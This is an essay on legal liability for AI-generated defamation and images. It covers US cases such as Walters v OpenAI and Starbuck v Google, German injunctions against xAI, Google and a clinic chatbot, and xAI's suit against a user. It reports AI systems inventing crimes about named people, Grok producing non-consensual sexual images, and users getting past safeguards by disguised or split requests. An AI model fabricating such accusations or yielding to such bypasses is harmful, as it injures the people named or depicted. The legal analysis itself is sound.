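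Walters sued OpenAI for defaming him to Riehl. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County Superior Court, a Georgia trial court, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the other side cannot win on the undisputed evidence. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: the reader, fault and damages.

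Cason asked whether a reasonable person "in Riehl's position" would have read ChatGPT's output as stating actual facts about Walters. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that the output could be wrong. He had also read in ChatGPT's output that the lawsuit was newer than its training data, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses." He did not believe the accusation. Cason concluded that the output had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law.

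Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took," which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Cason classed him as a public figure, since by his own account his show draws 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters called nobody to dispute this.

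The damages ground was the simplest. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction first, and he never did.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the suit "terrible" and thinks it therefore teaches only limited lessons, which seems right. The ruling also came from a Georgia trial court, so it does not bind other courts. As of November 15, 2026, *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey of AI libel disputes by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, had found no report of an appeal.

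### Would the same ruling hold for a public reply?

If an AI account had posted the summary about Walters under somebody's public post, the ground about the reader would probably fail, because it depended almost entirely on Riehl. Most people in a thread do not have the court papers, do not sit on the board and have not seen the model fail to open the link. Some of them would believe the accusation. In certain states, it does not matter whether they do. Judge Meghan Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that under Delaware law the plaintiff need not show that any recipient believed the statement.

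The ground about fault would hold up much better, since OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were the same wherever the text appeared. But the operator of an AI account, unlike the operator of a private chatbot, has chosen to publish every answer before anyone has read it. A plaintiff could call an expert to testify that this was careless. Goldman worries that judging care by industry standards favors OpenAI, which is large enough to set the standard. For AI accounts, that standard might favor the plaintiff, because most other platforms keep their assistants in private chats. The plaintiff could also cite Grok's better fact-checking results outside X as indirect evidence that a more accurate setup was available.

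The damages ground would depend on the plaintiff. A public post is more likely to cause a loss, but a plaintiff who admits to having lost nothing, as Walters did, would still have difficulty recovering damages.

### Disclaimers and strangers

Because the warnings mattered so much in *Walters*, companies have an obvious reason to rely on them. In its terms of use, OpenAI tells users not to treat the output as a "sole source of truth," as quoted in a commentary on the ruling by the AEI, a Washington think tank. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's more ambitious argument, made earlier in the case, that the output can never really count as a statement of fact because it is "probabilistic." In January 2026, according to Mealey's, Google similarly told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe that its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search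 results, convey facts.

These arguments are much weaker when strangers read the reply. A donor may never have used the chatbot, read its terms, or seen a warning on the account's profile page. Even if operators put a general warning on every reply that AI makes mistakes, a donor who read it would not know that the list of funders is right and the fine is invented. A newspaper probably could not avoid libel law by printing on its front page that some of its stories are false.

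People also ask these accounts to check facts, and the experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that readers believe the answers. An operator that encourages this use will struggle to argue that no reasonable reader takes the answers as factual. Quinn Emanuel, whose memo also advises AI companies, expects that marketing AI tools as accurate research assistants may keep courts from accepting that argument.

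Neither 2026 ruling against Google decided how much a disclaimer protects against liability. In the Delaware case, Adams declined to consider Google's warnings because nothing in the record showed which users had seen them. In *Keene v. Google*, a federal judge in Illinois found that it was in dispute whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Goldman remarks that such lawsuits would be moot if disclaimers were enough to defeat liability.

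Disclaimers may still help a company show that it wasn't at fault. Cason counted OpenAI's warnings among the precautions that showed it had been careful, and a company could make the same argument about a public reply. But it would need to explain how a warning the donors never saw protected the food bank.

### Wolf River Electric: a private plaintiff with lost contracts

A Minnesota solar company has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Late in 2024, LTL LED, doing business as Wolf River Electric, noticed that customers were canceling. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* recounts that some of them said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026)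 quotes an AI-generated statement that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General."

Wolf River sued in Ramsey County District Court, a state court, in March 2025. Its complaint alleges that none of the sources Google's AI Overview listed for the claim contained it. One customer allegedly canceled a $150,000 contract on March 5, 2025, even after the chief executive explained that the statements were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

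In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh calls this case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones, because the plaintiff does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial losses. The case also resembles a public reply more closely than *Walters* does. Ordinary people saw the statement while deciding whether to do business with the company, and the list of sources made it look reliable.

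Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court on January 9, 2026, because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. His decision did not address whether the AI Overview was libelous. By November 15, 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of a ruling on the merits from the state court.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has a harder case to win because both sides agree for now that he is a public figure and must prove actual malice. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) focuses on Bard, Google's first chatbot, which allegedly tied Starbuck to a white supremacist in 2023 and offered arguments for executing him. Those statements are background to the lawsuit, which is over 22 later statements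 that Starbuck says Google's AI tools made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. According to the complaint, they included claims that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol and that he had shot a man in the leg. Some mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

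On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss. As in *Bouck*, the judge had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. Delaware requires the plaintiff to show only a possible case, while federal courts require a plausible one. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion that included Volokh, lists Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules" among its topics.

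Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements. He answered that two people had asked him about such claims, and that output from Google's AI put the number of users who had received false information about him from it at 2,843,917. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim the tool habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on its count. Adams replied that she could not assume the AI's output was always false, and that the count was at least possible. She warned that Starbuck may later find it hard to prove who received which statements. Such proof would have been far easier for a plaintiff with a link to a public reply.

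Google also argued that Starbuck had not alleged actual malice. Starbuck pointed to complaints he had posted on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and to letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but she found it possible that they described the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. She distinguished *Walters* partly because the plaintiff there had no evidence that anybody at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer. She also rejected Google's remaining argument, that Starbuck had not alleged damages as Tennessee law requires, because he had described emotional distress.

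The ruling leaves most of the difficult questions open. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that. She also did not decide what effect disclaimers have, whose state of mind counts inside a company that builds an AI tool, or whether Delaware or Tennessee law applies.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Adams let the allegation stand. Before any evidence was in, she would not rule out that the tool "can review and understand its own programming" and had described it accurately.

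Adams called the theory "sensational," and Clay Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), a commentary for the AEI, quotes the word and asks in its subtitle what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker." The admission is very weak evidence. A language model produces sentences about its own design the same way it produces sentences about Starbuck, and a user who keeps asking whether it is biased can often get it to agree. The model would normally have no access to what Google's executives think of him. The admission may still matter because it helped Starbuck reach discovery, where he can look for better evidence in Google's documents.

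The system prompt may be the most revealing document for an AI account, because people at the operator write it. An instruction to portray a certain politician as corrupt would be real evidence of intent. But Grok's July 2025 instruction not to fear offending people proves little about libel, since a statement can be offensive and true.

### Finding fault when nobody read the post

Courts look for fault in people, not in the model, and Quinn Emanuel doubts that a probabilistic model can "know" whether its next word is true. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must "bring home" actual malice to those responsible for the publication, as Adams noted. At a newspaper, these would usually be the reporter and the editor. With an AI account, a court has to look at people who made decisions before the reply existed or learned of it afterwards.

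In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, written before any of these rulings, Volokh argued that Section 230 does not cover what a model composes and that an accusation is still a factual claim even with a disclaimer. He also argued that a company does not act with actual malice just because it knows its model makes errors, since it must know about the particular statement. But if somebody tells the company that its model is making a specific false accusation, and the company does not try to block it, the company can no longer say it did not know. Volokh also thought that private plaintiffs with provable losses could sue over negligent design, for instance if the company had no software to check whether quotations in the output were real.

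*Walters* is consistent with much of this, although Cason gave disclaimers more weight than Volokh did. She rejected the idea that releasing a model with a known tendency to err is negligent in itself. Newspapers also know that they will print mistakes. A plaintiff might get further by showing that the operator knew something more specific. If an operator's own tests showed that one in fifty replies about named people invented a crime, and the operator kept publishing replies unread, a jury could well find that careless. It would probably still fall short of actual malice, because the operator would know that some replies were false without doubting the particular one at issue.

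A claim about **design** requires the plaintiff to name a precaution the company should have taken, which Walters did not do. The food bank could suggest, for example, that the account decline to accuse anyone of a crime without linking to a source, or that a person review such replies before they appear. It would then need an expert to show that the precaution was practical and would have caught the sentence about the fine. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley saw many obstacles to holding companies liable for what models generate, and warned that the outcome will depend on technical details. They also urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

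Notifying the company is the most promising route for a public figure, but Quinn Emanuel observes that courts normally measure fault at the moment of publication. If the food bank complains an hour after the reply appears, the complaint is not evidence of what the company knew when the account posted it. Adams cites rulings that treat a refusal to retract as possible evidence of actual malice, so leaving the reply up carries some risk for the operator. The food bank's position is much stronger if the account repeats the accusation, because that is a new publication and the company has already been warned.

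James Keene, an author whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained to Google that month, and alleges that the company apologized privately and blamed an unknown error. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his amended complaint of October 14, 2026, an Overview still reported a life sentence in June 2026, another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July, and a third called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene treats these statements as one failure to act on his warnings. As a limited public figure, he has to prove actual malice.

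The repeated claim about a life sentence fits Volokh's argument well, if Keene can prove his account. The claim about gun dealing is harder, because Google can argue that a complaint about murder gave it no notice of a claim about guns. A rule that required notice of each exact sentence would be nearly useless against software that rewords its answers. But a company that blocked everything about Keene in response would also suppress accurate information, perhaps including answers about other people with his name.

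The food bank should therefore write to the operator as soon as it sees the reply, quote the sentence, attach proof that the state never fined it, and ask for a correction. It should describe the false accusation broadly enough to cover other wordings. If another resident tags the account a month later and the account repeats the claim about a fraud fine, the food bank will have a much stronger case over the second reply than over the first.

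## How have German and other European courts decided who answers for the post?

In Germany, the food bank would probably have a good case over the first reply. German courts can forbid a false and damaging statement even if no one was at fault, so it matters much less that nobody at the company read the sentence about the fine. The main dispute is over whose statement it is, and German courts have so far attributed it to the company that runs the AI. The Regional Court of Hamburg did so in 2025 for a reply by @grok. In May 2026, a court in Hamm did so for a clinic's chatbot, and a court in Munich for Google's search summaries. The Hamburg and Munich rulings are interim orders, and the Hamm ruling was still open to appeal in June. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, does not appear to have ruled on generated text yet.

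### Campact v. xAI

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns and, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, is funded by private donations. On August 6, 2025, @grok replied in German to the user @LEFreunde with a list of institutions that it said had relied heavily on state funding since 2005. It included Campact and claimed that a high share of the association's money came from federal funds. It cited the television news program *Tagesschau* and reports of the German parliament as sources, but no particular broadcast or document.

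The court's order does not reproduce the user's question. In translation, the reply begins "Some examples of institutions in Germany", so the user had probably asked for examples. Nothing in the order indicates that the user had mentioned Campact.

On September 23, 2025, seven weeks after the post, the Hamburg Regional Court banned xAI from repeating the offending passages (LG Hamburg, 2025, case 324 O 461/25). xAI risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. The court first explained that it could hear a case against an American company because the reply was in German, appeared under a German post, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

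The judges then concluded that an average reader would think Campact received government money. Campact denied this. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to provide evidence that it was true. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no such evidence, so the court treated the claim as false. This rule would help the food bank a good deal, because in Germany it could deny the fine and leave the operator to look for evidence of one, while in an American libel case it has to show that the state never fined it.

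xAI gained nothing from the fact that a machine had written the reply. The judges saw no reason to think that X users discount the account's statements for that reason. On the contrary, they noted, the AI itself describes its statements as fact-based, so users will give them particular weight. *Walters* came out the other way on this point, but that ruling concerned one well-informed reader, while the Hamburg court was considering everybody on X.

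The court held in two sentences that xAI must answer for the AI's statements because it operates the account and, by presenting them there, has "at any rate" made them its own. In its order, the court did not discuss the role of the user who requested the post or the protection that EU law gives to hosts.

The ruling is the closest any court has come to the question of who speaks when an AI account replies, but it is a weak precedent. The judges had heard only one side on the facts, and they decided without a hearing because the matter was urgent and the post was still online. They set the value in dispute at 10,000 euros, which is used to determine the fees and is not awarded to Campact.

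When heise online reported on the order, xAI could still challenge it, and no court had yet given judgment in full proceedings. No appeal or later judgment appears to have followed. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that a defendant can accept an interim injunction as a final settlement, so the dispute may be over. Complying may also have been easy. When heise online tested Grok after the order, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact.

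### The company's own words, and words it has adopted

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for a statement that violates someone's rights, as explained by LG München I (2026), the Munich court that ruled on Google's summaries. A **direct** interferer causes the violation by its own conduct. An **indirect** interferer knowingly contributes to a violation, for instance by supporting someone else's conduct, although it could legally have prevented the violation. The usual example is a search engine that links to a libelous website. The search engine generally has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

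A company can become directly liable by making a statement itself or by adopting someone else's. In a 2018 case about Google's search results, the Federal Court of Justice said that a company adopts content when a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that it has visibly taken responsibility for that content. The court added that judges should be cautious about finding adoption, and that merely listing a link is not enough.

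So direct liability is the legal result, and adoption is one way to establish it. The distinction matters in practice because adoption depends on how the account presents a claim. Suppose the account writes that a neighbor further up the thread accuses the food bank of fraud, and makes clear that it has not checked the accusation. The operator could argue that it distanced itself from the neighbor's words. That argument becomes much harder to make if the account adds "This is correct." If the model invented the fine, presentation will not help, because the operator has no one else's words to distance itself from.

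That makes the Hamburg court's reliance on adoption slightly odd. A company normally adopts someone else's statement, but the judges never identified who had made the claim about Campact before xAI adopted it. As far as the order shows, the user had not. The words "at any rate" suggest that the judges considered adoption sufficient and saw no need to decide whether xAI had also made the statement itself. When a model has made up the text, it seems simpler to say that the company made the statement, as the Munich court did eight months later.

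### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the online shop of a Munich publishing group together with the German word for "scam," which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered yes, the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It had mixed up the publisher with other companies. One source it linked was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publisher.

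The group and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the complainants to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Google argued in court that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. LG München I disagreed and issued an injunction on May 28, 2026 (26 O 869/26). It found that the Overview was Google's own statement because the text summarized the results in new words under its own headings, opened by confirming the searcher's suspicion and, more importantly, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for what the AI produced because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

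Some of the claims may have come from customer reviews, such as that the publisher kept demanding money from people who had already paid, or failed to unlock digital content they had bought. For these, the judges' second argument was that Google had adopted the reviewers' claims by formulating new statements from them. If the model in the food bank example faithfully condenses a newspaper's mistake, the company may have its best case for Section 230 protection in the United States, but it would probably lose in Munich, where paraphrasing was enough for adoption and an unverified source did not prove the claim true.

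Google also argued that reasonable users would see from the links that the summary was based on other people's pages and know to check it. The court replied that the summary went beyond those pages, so its content could not all have come from them. It added that a person who makes a false statement remains responsible for it even if further research would expose the error. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges also said the feature would be of little use if everyone had to open all the links anyway.

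This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a public reply. Most of Grok's fact-checking replies do not link to a source, so readers often have nothing to check them against. PPC Land concludes that labeling text as AI-generated does not shift the work of checking onto the reader, which is a fair reading because the summary carried such a label. But a warning about reliability could still make a difference, since the judges also observed that the summary contained no hint that its content might be unreliable. TCI Law therefore suggests a prominent disclaimer at the beginning of the summary, and doubts that Google's present one, in small gray type at the end, would be enough.

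Google did win on two points. The court rejected the publishers' objection to a conclusion that readers might draw from the text but that the text did not state. It also refused to stop Google from saying that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because this claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Accusing a charity of fraud is more damaging, so the burden of proof would very likely fall on the operator in the food bank's case.

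The injunction is provisional. Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and TCI Law did not know whether it had. PPC Land quotes Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam, who also calls the decision preliminary but considers its arguments very relevant to liability for similar services.

### The clinic's chatbot

Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick and are social media personalities with their own reality show, according to DLA Piper (2026). In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. In two other answers, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and nothing else on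 the website indicated that they had.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and later published the judgment, which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm delivered on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify argued, much as the operator of an AI account might, that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on the answers, and that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. An outside firm had built the chatbot for Aesthetify, using only the company's own accurate texts.

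The judges accepted that no human had chosen the individual answers, but they did not think this mattered, because Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and could control how it communicated. They inferred that control from how quickly the company had fixed the problem, with an instruction in the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist." They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, whose output the Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the company offering it. They concluded that the operator of a chatbot or "social bot" acts through it, because the operator has sufficient influence over the system and sets it in motion.

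The court also held that the chatbot was not a third party. Aesthetify had argued for the more lenient rules that apply to companies whose services other people misuse, such as online marketplaces. Those rules require another person who commits the violation, and the court found no one other than Aesthetify who had. Aesthetify was liable even though a contractor had done the programming, because German competition law makes a business answer for those it hires. If courts extended this approach to personality rights, an operator that licensed its model from another developer could not answer the food bank's claim by pointing to that developer.

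Like Google, Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes. The Hamm judges replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. They cited no study for this broad claim, and the public's views of AI are changing. They argued more convincingly that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot to talk to customers if customers distrusted it.

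The food bank would need a different legal basis for its lawsuit. It would rely on its personality rights, as Campact did, while the Hamm court applied a law against unfair competition, which covers statements a business makes to promote its own sales. The operator of an AI account may also have less control than a clinic that can block one word, because a list of filters cannot prevent every false accusation by an account that discusses everyone and everything. But the court's main argument does not require the operator to prevent them all, because an operator that decides to run such an account and can change its instructions has the influence the judges described.

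DLA Piper sees the case as one of the emerging signs that judges will hold a chatbot's statements to the same liability standards as static text. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June 2026. The Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new.

The courts in Hamm and Munich both issued injunctions even though each company had changed its system before the judgment. German courts presume that someone who has violated a right may do so again. To remove that presumption, a company usually has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement, and neither company had signed one. In Google's case, the judges added that the algorithms might produce the same statements again. A deleted reply or a quiet correction would therefore not end the food bank's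 claim.

### Why the hosting exemption fits a company's own account badly

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, contains the European rule closest to Section 230. Under Article 6(1), a company that stores information provided by a user is not liable for that information unless it knows the information is illegal. Once the company finds out, it must remove the material quickly or lose the exemption. The act separately requires the largest platforms to manage systemic risks, and regulators enforce that duty.

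The exemption covers the resident's question about the food bank but not the answer, because the resident did not provide the sentence about the fine. The exemption applies to storing users' posts, not to composing posts. LG München I made the same distinction when it refused to apply Article 6(1) to Google, which the court thought was doing more than hosting.

Responsibility is less clear when one company runs the account and another runs the platform. As under Section 230, X could claim protection for a false post by Perplexity's account because Perplexity is a user of X, but only until X learns of the problem. In Europe, X could try the same argument for Grok. According to the Amsterdam District Court (2026), an Irish company operates X in the European Economic Area and a separate American company provides Grok, so the Irish company could call @grok another company's account. But Article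 6(2) withdraws the exemption when the user acts under the host's authority or control, so a court would have to examine how the two companies work together. The Hamburg court avoided this question because Campact's order was directed at xAI as the account's operator, not at the platform.

A company that qualified for the exemption would still have less protection than under Section 230, because Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a host to stop or prevent a violation. LG München I also relied on this provision, and the publishers wanted only an injunction. The exemption would matter more if the food bank sought compensation for lost donations, though under German law it would then also have to show intent or negligence. None of these three German cases involved a claim for that kind of loss.

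### An Amsterdam order about control

A Dutch judge has ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing certain images without deciding whose images they were. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in Amsterdam after the episode of December and January. The companies said in interim proceedings that they shared Offlimits's aims and had taken effective measures. On March 9, 2026, their lawyers categorically denied that Grok still let users create sexual images of real people without consent. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing.

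The companies argued that the user makes the picture and merely "uses Grok as a tool." On March 26, the Amsterdam District Court held that this argument did not prevent an injunction. It reasoned that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to stop unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them alongside the users. The court banned xAI from generating or distributing undressed images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also prohibited the X companies from offering Grok on the platform while Grok violates these bans, with a narrower prohibition for the American company. Each of the three defendants faces a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day it does not comply, up to 10 million euros.

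The Dutch judge departed from the German approach by calling xAI an "internet intermediary" with control over Grok, a description the company might welcome in a dispute about who made the images. The legal grounds also differed. The ban on undressing people rested on data protection law and the other ban on a general duty of care toward society, so the judge did not have to decide whether anyone had made a statement. That may be enough for people who mainly want the images to stop, but it would not help someone who needed to show that xAI was the author.

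No appeal ruling appears to have followed. Jess Asato is suing over similar images in London, where the High Court has not yet decided who was responsible.

### How a higher court could narrow these rulings

At least one German court has ruled in a company's favor. In September 2025, doctors asked the Regional Court of Frankfurt to stop an AI Overview about a medical procedure. PPC Land reports that they lost because the court found the text was not false when read as a whole, but that the judges accepted Google could in principle be liable for Overviews that are objectively wrong. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) also says the decision does not exclude Google's liability. The ruling therefore gives little support to a company whose AI has clearly made something up.

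Companies have a better argument in a 2013 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete. There, too, software produced something new, suggesting search terms that linked a person's name to damaging words. The court held that Google was responsible for its suggestions in principle, but had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The operator of an AI account could ask for the same treatment, since it can't read every reply in advance either.

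LG München I rejected the comparison because autocomplete suggests a question, while an AI Overview provides an answer. The court also thought Google could check its summaries against their source pages. The judges added that limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would leave some victims with no one to sue, because the websites had never made the false claim and Google could say the error was not obvious. The Hamm court pointed out that competition law no longer uses the 2013 rule. It said that even under that rule, Aesthetify should have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications and should have tested the chatbot first.

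The Munich judges said that one might consider requiring a company to check a statement only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. TCI Law points out that if an AI company is responsible before anyone complains, its safest course is to stop its system from saying anything negative about anyone, which would also stop it from warning a user about a fraudulent email.

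The choice between these rules may matter less for an injunction than for compensation. Victims usually write to the company before they sue, so the company has notice by then, but donors may see the false reply and stop giving before the food bank discovers it. A notice rule would suit AI accounts less well than search suggestions, because an AI account's operator can choose to answer fewer questions about named people.

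German courts have also not settled whether an operator answers for a false reply that a user provoked with a slanted question. The Hamm judges expressly left this open because the questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot had been neutral. The resident's question about the food bank was neutral too, but a request such as "@grok tell everyone this food bank was fined for fraud" would not be.

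## When does responsibility fall on the person who asked for the post?

The requester's responsibility grows with how much of the harmful content the request already contains. Someone who asks an open question should bear almost no responsibility for the reply, but a person who orders the account to repeat a lie should be held responsible for it. Even when the requester supplied the lie, the company is seldom free of liability, because the law can hold two parties liable for one post.

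xAI has put the emphasis on users. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, quotes a post of January 6 in which Musk took the same line as X's safety team: anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." In July, the company sued a user.

### The model as a tool

If someone types a libel on a word processor, they are its author, and nobody blames the software company. One can make the same argument about a model, which writes nothing until a person asks. The requester is also the only party to the request who knows its purpose, or whether a woman pictured in the post agreed to it. Holding requesters liable would deter people who mean harm and leave the tool available to everyone else.

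Musk's comparison with uploading is imperfect, though, because uploaders have seen the picture they publish, while people who tag an AI account haven't seen what it will post. An AI account asked about a food bank's funders may also add a sentence about a fraud fine, which a word processor would not do. The strength of the tool argument therefore depends on how closely the request is connected to the harmful part of the reply.

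### Four grades of request

No court has adopted a scale for requests, but the food bank example shows how much they can differ.

| Request | Example | What the requester supplies | Who plausibly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "@grok who funds this food bank?" | The subject | The operator |
| Leading question | "@grok why did the state fine this food bank?" | The subject and a false assumption | The operator for confirming it, the requester for implying it |
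| Order to state a falsehood | "@grok tell everyone this food bank was fined for fraud" | The accusation | The requester, and often the operator too |
| Deliberate bypass | A disguised request that gets the accusation past a filter | The accusation and the trick | Mainly the requester, but also the operator if the safeguard was poor |

A resident who asks an open question has said nothing false and had no reason to expect an accusation in reply. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the resident, since it also covers users. The resident could lose that protection by reposting the reply with the comment "So they're crooks," because the comment is the resident's own new statement.

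A **leading question** can imply a factual claim. "Was this food bank ever fined?" leaves the matter open, but "Why did the state fine this food bank?" implies that it was fined, and the resident has published that implication before the account replies. If the account then confirms the fine and makes up an amount, the operator's system produced both. The court in Hamm left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer. A slanted question seems a poor excuse for a false answer from an account that people use to check facts, because many of them will ask when they have heard something false.

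Someone who gives an **order** to state a falsehood has already made the accusation in public and is asking for it to be repeated under a name that some readers trust. The requester's liability is fairly clear if they knew the accusation was false or were careless about whether it was true. But repeating a libel also counts as publishing it, so the operator may be liable too, if it was at fault and Section 230 does not protect it. Most of the known requests from the image episode were also orders, such as "Remove her clothes," and users did not have to trick the system into following them.

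The company has its best case for holding the requester responsible when that person bypassed a safeguard. Someone who asks for the accusation as a line in a play, or spreads it over several innocent-looking requests, shows that they intended to get it published and knew the operator was trying to prevent that. The company still has to show that a real safeguard existed. According to Claims Journal, Reuters found in early February that Grok kept producing sexualized images even when users warned that the people shown had not consented.

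The requester is also not always the person who steered the reply. A neighbor could plant the accusation further up the thread and wait for someone else to tag the account. If the resident then tagged it with an innocent question, the neighbor would be most to blame despite having requested nothing.

### xAI's suit against a user

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and used Grok to make sexually explicit images from them. Maruf reports that he also allegedly opened several xAI accounts and wrote "misleading prompts" to get past the safeguards, which would make this a bypass. In *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, Brittain (2026) quotes xAI's description of "a calculated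 scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends."

xAI's claims are contractual and rest on its terms of service and acceptable use policy, which forbid users from undressing real people in pictures, violating their privacy or sexualizing children. The company seeks a declaration that Harwood broke the terms, unspecified damages, and an order permanently barring him from Grok.

It also relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reproduces the clause, which requires users to pay for claims and legal fees "in any way related to" their use of the service, their "User Content or Outputs," or harm to third parties. xAI wants Harwood to cover its costs if the people in his pictures sue the company.

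That clause doesn't distinguish between degrees of responsibility. Read literally, it would make the resident who asked an innocent question about funding pay xAI's legal fees if the food bank sued over the answer, provided the resident had agreed to those terms.

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for users' wrongdoing, but he objects to this suit. He could not recall another platform suing a user for using its tools, and he saw no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so it was unclear what there was to indemnify. He also recalls that during the image episode Musk had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect." Masnick argues that the complaint leaves out the company's part in building and promoting the feature. Because the complaint rests on breach of the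 terms, xAI could bring a similar case against someone who had broken no law.

xAI can point to its enforcement record. It told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These are substantial numbers, but they don't tell a court how often Grok refused such requests in the first place.

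*xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Even a win for xAI might settle little about public replies, because the reported allegations concern xAI accounts, not tagged requests on X, and the defendant, who faces criminal charges, may not put much effort into contesting a civil suit.

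### Asato v. SpaceXSI

Jess Asato's lawsuit in London, filed on June 3, 2026, seeks to hold xAI responsible for pictures that other people requested. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users prompted Grok in January to produce pictures of her in a bikini and a video that showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. Other users reshared the images on X and used them to make more.

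Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Her central argument is that the company did much more than carry out users' requests. She says it rewrote the requests, published the results, and pulled images from across the internet. In November she accused the company of admitting all this while claiming to be "a neutral bystander."

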